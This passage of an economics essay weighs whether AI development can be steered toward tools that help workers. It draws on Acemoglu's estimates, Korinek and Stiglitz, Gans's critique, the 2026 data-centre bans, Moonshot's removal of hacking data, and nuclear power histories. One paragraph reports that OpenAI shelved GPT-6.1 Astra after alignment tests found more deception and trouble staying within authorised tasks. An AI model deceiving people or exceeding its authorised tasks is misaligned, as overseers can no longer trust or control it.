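Each ratio is the amount of automation technology divided by the amount of technology that makes workers more productive. $\sigma$ measures how easily production can shift between the inputs that the two technologies use. $\delta$ measures path dependence, or how much past inventions in a field make the next one there easier. Acemoglu puts $\tau$ at 0.07 and estimates $\sigma$ at 1.69 and $\delta$ at 0.23 from patents in 66 countries. The exponent is then about 2.8 and the result is 0.82, so the best ratio would be 18 per cent lower than the one the market produces.

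The harm is modest, at about 1 per cent of consumption, or 0.2 per cent if only half of workers earn more than they could elsewhere. The patent data end in 2015, and AI could affect many more jobs than industrial robots do. Still, Acemoglu's estimates for the part of the problem he can measure support correcting the tax code more than treating the harm as an emergency. They leave out his larger worries, such as inequality and fashions among researchers.

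Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026) apply the argument to AI in *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence*, where they imagine three tools for aircraft maintenance. One would guide "any kid with a screwdriver" through a repair, as a step towards robots that work without people. Another would help a trained technician diagnose faults and practise on realistic cases. An airline could want either of these, since both could make maintenance cheaper and more reliable.

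They give several reasons why firms would favour the first. Workers whose knowledge is essential can insist on high pay, so managers may gain by making them replaceable even if the firm produces less. The American tax code taxes hiring people much more heavily than buying software that does their work. Developers already sell automation to large companies and build on what they have. Many also see a machine that outdoes people at everything as the highest aim of their field.

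Acemoglu and colleagues admit that nobody has authoritative figures on how much AI development goes in each direction, and that their own evidence is anecdotal. They also allow that helpful tools may be less profitable. Their most practical proposal concerns health care, where American government insurance pays 43 per cent of a $4.9 trillion bill and could reward tools that let nurses do more. They cite as precedent a 2009 law that used payments and penalties to get hospitals to keep electronic records. About 10 per cent of hospitals had them at the start, and nearly all did within a decade. The law's success is good evidence that a government can spread a technology, but weaker evidence that it can decide which one gets invented.

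### Korinek and Stiglitz on steering

In *Steering Technological Progress*, Korinek and Stiglitz (2021) show that whether it is worth accepting less productive machines to raise workers' pay depends on whether a government can redistribute money. If it can do so at no cost, it should pick the most productive technology and share the output afterwards, as the second welfare theorem suggests. If it can't redistribute, its choice of technology may be the only way to raise poorer people's incomes.

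Suppose the worker-friendly machines in the hundred-person economy produced 250 units instead of 300, with labour again receiving 40 per cent. The ninety would get 105 units, which is less than the 119 they would get from the more productive machines with the tax, but nearly twice the 54 they would get from those machines without it. Steering is therefore most valuable where the tax is politically impossible, although owners who can block a tax may also be able to block steering.

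The case for steering weakens again if AI becomes capable enough. In the newer version of their paper, Korinek and Stiglitz (2026) find that the benefits of steering rise at first as technology devalues labour, then fall beyond a threshold, after which the best policy shifts towards redistribution. If machines did almost everything, steering might double labour's share from 1 to 2 per cent, and the ninety would gain only about 2.4 units out of 300. At that stage, they would steer technology more towards human well-being than towards making workers productive. Even before then, they think firms pay too little attention to the meaning and company that people get from their jobs, because the market doesn't price those things properly.

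In *Steering AI to Enhance Jobs and Prepare for Future Transformation*, an article for the Institute for New Economic Thinking, Korinek treats steering AI as a way to gain time to develop other means of sharing income.

### Can anyone tell which technologies will help workers?

Gans, in *WTF is pro-worker AI*, doubts that anyone can steer AI development toward tools that help workers. Acemoglu and colleagues sort new technologies into five kinds and regard only one, the kind that creates new tasks for people, as clearly good for workers. Even a tool that makes people better at their jobs may not qualify. If AI lets each translator finish twice as many pages and customers want only 20 per cent more, there will be work for 40 per cent fewer translators.

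Acemoglu and colleagues are also lukewarm about tools that let less expert people do expert work, because the experts may lose pay. Gans replies that schools do the same thing. Universal literacy ended the high pay of people who could read, he argues, and nobody calls it bad for workers. He also questions one of their model cases, an AI assistant for teachers. He thinks nobody can know beforehand whether it would lead schools to hire more teachers or would let people with less training do the job.

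The supporters of steering don't seem to agree on which technologies complement workers either. In 2021, Korinek and Stiglitz praised navigation systems because they let people who don't know a city work as drivers. Under the scheme of Acemoglu and colleagues, these systems would have mixed effects, because they also reduce the value of knowing the city. Korinek and Stiglitz also find that, under the conditions they consider most realistic, a government that wants higher wages should favour inventions that improve machines over inventions that improve workers, which few officials would guess. The economists' statement *We Must Act Now* asks for AI that "complements humans" but doesn't explain how to recognise it.

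Gans would start by asking what the market fails to price, as economists did with pollution. Acemoglu had similarly argued in 2023 that a government can correct a measurable hidden cost without being good at picking winners. The objection that governments pick winners badly is therefore strong against grants for particular inventions, which somebody has to judge before they exist, but much weaker against taxing labour and software equally, because firms would then find out for themselves which tools were worth buying.

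### Blocked, altered and delayed AI in 2026

Voters can slow AI down by restricting the data centres it depends on, even if they have no particular view of AI. On November 3, 2026, Americans voted on 41 local measures about data centres in ten states and backed restrictions or bans in all but one, according to *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026). Ohio had 21 of the measures. Four communities there banned data centres that use more than 25 megawatts, and five banned all data centres. Voters were worried about electricity, water, noise and land.

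A ban on data centres in one town may only move them to the next, but many bans together are harder to avoid. The consultancy McKinsey cites a count of at least 75 American projects, worth about $130 billion, that local opposition blocked or delayed in the first three months of 2026, as many as in all of 2025. That sum equals about 15 per cent of what American companies spend on data centres in a year, though companies may still build some of the projects later or elsewhere. In July, New York's governor signed the first statewide freeze on permits for large data centres. Directed technical change suggests that if sites and electricity become scarce, developers will have more reason to look for methods that need less computing power, so the restrictions could end up making AI more efficient.

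Before releasing Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model that anyone can download, the Chinese laboratory Moonshot removed material related to cyberattacks from the training data. On Moonshot's test of exploiting real software flaws, the released version solved 81 per cent of the tasks and a version trained on the full data solved 90.5 per cent, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026). The removal doubled the failure rate but took away only about a sixth of the improvement over the previous model, Kimi K3, which had solved 33.3 per cent. The released model still came within a point of Claude Opus 5.5 on a coding test.

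Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, explains why the hacking skill was so hard to remove. Moonshot had not set out to teach the model to hack. The ability grew out of security material scattered through its general training, and Moonshot kept the ordinary coding tasks, which presumably teach some of the same things. This is a rare measured case of a developer choosing to build a less capable model than it could have. It also suggests that a developer may not be able to fully remove one ability while keeping related ones. Moonshot said it did not want free models to extend what AI can do in cyberattacks, but a rival free model from DeepSeek had already scored 85.7 per cent on the same test.

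In September, OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). The model reportedly showed more deception and had trouble staying within authorised tasks. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November instead, so customers waited only a few weeks longer for a new model. Shelving a model also limits its diffusion without removing the capability, because the company still has the model.

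In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Dario Amodei proposed a law to control the pace of AI development. Developers would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before letting a much stronger model help build the next one. Suppose each generation normally takes six months, the wait is two and a half months, and no useful work happens during the wait. Four generations would then take 34 months instead of 24. If AI had already cut the time for a generation to one month, four would take 14 months instead of four. The rule would therefore slow a very fast takeoff proportionally far more than ordinary progress. In practice the delay would be shorter, because researchers could keep working with the older model. Amodei opposes a general pause. His proposal also includes outside testing and would let the government block risky training runs.

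### Nuclear power in four countries

All of these cases are too recent for anyone to know how long their effects will last, but civil nuclear power has a record of about seventy years. Italy was among the world's largest producers of nuclear electricity in the mid-1960s, and its Trino plant had a reactor designed by the American company Westinghouse. In 1974, after oil prices had risen sharply, France began building reactors rapidly, using designs licensed from the same company. Italians voted against nuclear power in a 1987 referendum, the year after the Chernobyl disaster.

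| Country | What it did | Nuclear share of its electricity |
|---|---|---|
| France | Began a large building programme in 1974 | About three quarters in the 1990s, about two thirds in 2024 |
| Germany | Built many reactors, then closed the last in 2023 | About 30% in the late 1990s, none now |
| Italy | Closed its last reactors in 1990 | Under 5% in the 1980s, none since |
| Austria | Finished one plant but never started it | None |

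Austria's 1978 referendum on nuclear power was decided by about 30,000 votes out of 3.2 million, so the state of reactor technology is unlikely to have determined the result.

Choice doesn't explain every difference. Germany had plenty of coal, which made reactors less urgent there than in France. Italy is a better comparison with France because it also lacked its own fuel. For decades it has imported electricity, much of it from French reactors.

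All four countries got cheap and reliable power whatever they chose, but their choices did determine how it was made, and German electricity still produces several times as much carbon dioxide per unit as French. Barnett and colleagues' point that coal and gas can replace reactors, while nothing can replace AI, is a good reply to anyone who wants to do without AI altogether, but not to Acemoglu. Choosing between two kinds of AI is more like choosing between a reactor and a gas plant than like giving up electricity, because an airline that turns down the tool for untrained people can buy the one for technicians.

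### A different destination or only a later date?

In 2025 Italy's government approved a draft law to bring nuclear power back. If reactors return, someone could describe the decades without them as a delay. The argument over whether choices change which technology is built, or only when, can easily come to depend on how long one is willing to wait. A useful test needs to specify what would happen once the economic or political pressure stopped.

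In Acemoglu's model, whether a five-year subsidy for worker-friendly tools has a lasting effect depends on $\delta\sigma$. If $\delta\sigma$ is greater than 1, a field with a head start keeps attracting more scientists, so a temporary push can permanently change the direction of technology. If it is less than 1, the mix of inventions drifts back towards what prices and taxes favour. His main estimates are about 0.4 for automation, 0.1 for medicine and 0.5 for cars. On those figures, the subsidy would change only when inventions arrive, while a permanent change in taxes would change which kinds are developed in the long run. However, the figures for automation and cars come from patents that mostly predate modern AI, and the one for medicine comes from counts of research articles. Path dependence may be stronger when thousands of products run on a few companies' models.

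To test Moonshot's cuts, researchers could train each new generation with and without the removed material. If the 9.5-point gap persisted or grew, the cuts would be making a lasting difference, but if it closed, they would only have delayed the skill. Their effect would also depend on how cheaply outsiders could train the missing ability back into the public version.

Data centre bans such as Ohio's should be judged by whether they change the world's total computing power. If they don't, they have only changed where the data centres are built. To test whether taxes can steer which AI tools are built, economists would need to compare countries that have access to the same models but tax labour and software differently, and see whether their firms develop different tools and pay different wages ten years later.

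Amodei's waiting period is designed only to delay AI, and it might not even do that if a foreign rival ignored it. It could do more if the tests during those weeks led a developer to retrain or abandon a model. A register of every model that entered the waiting period, what the testers found, and what the developer then changed would show how often that happened.
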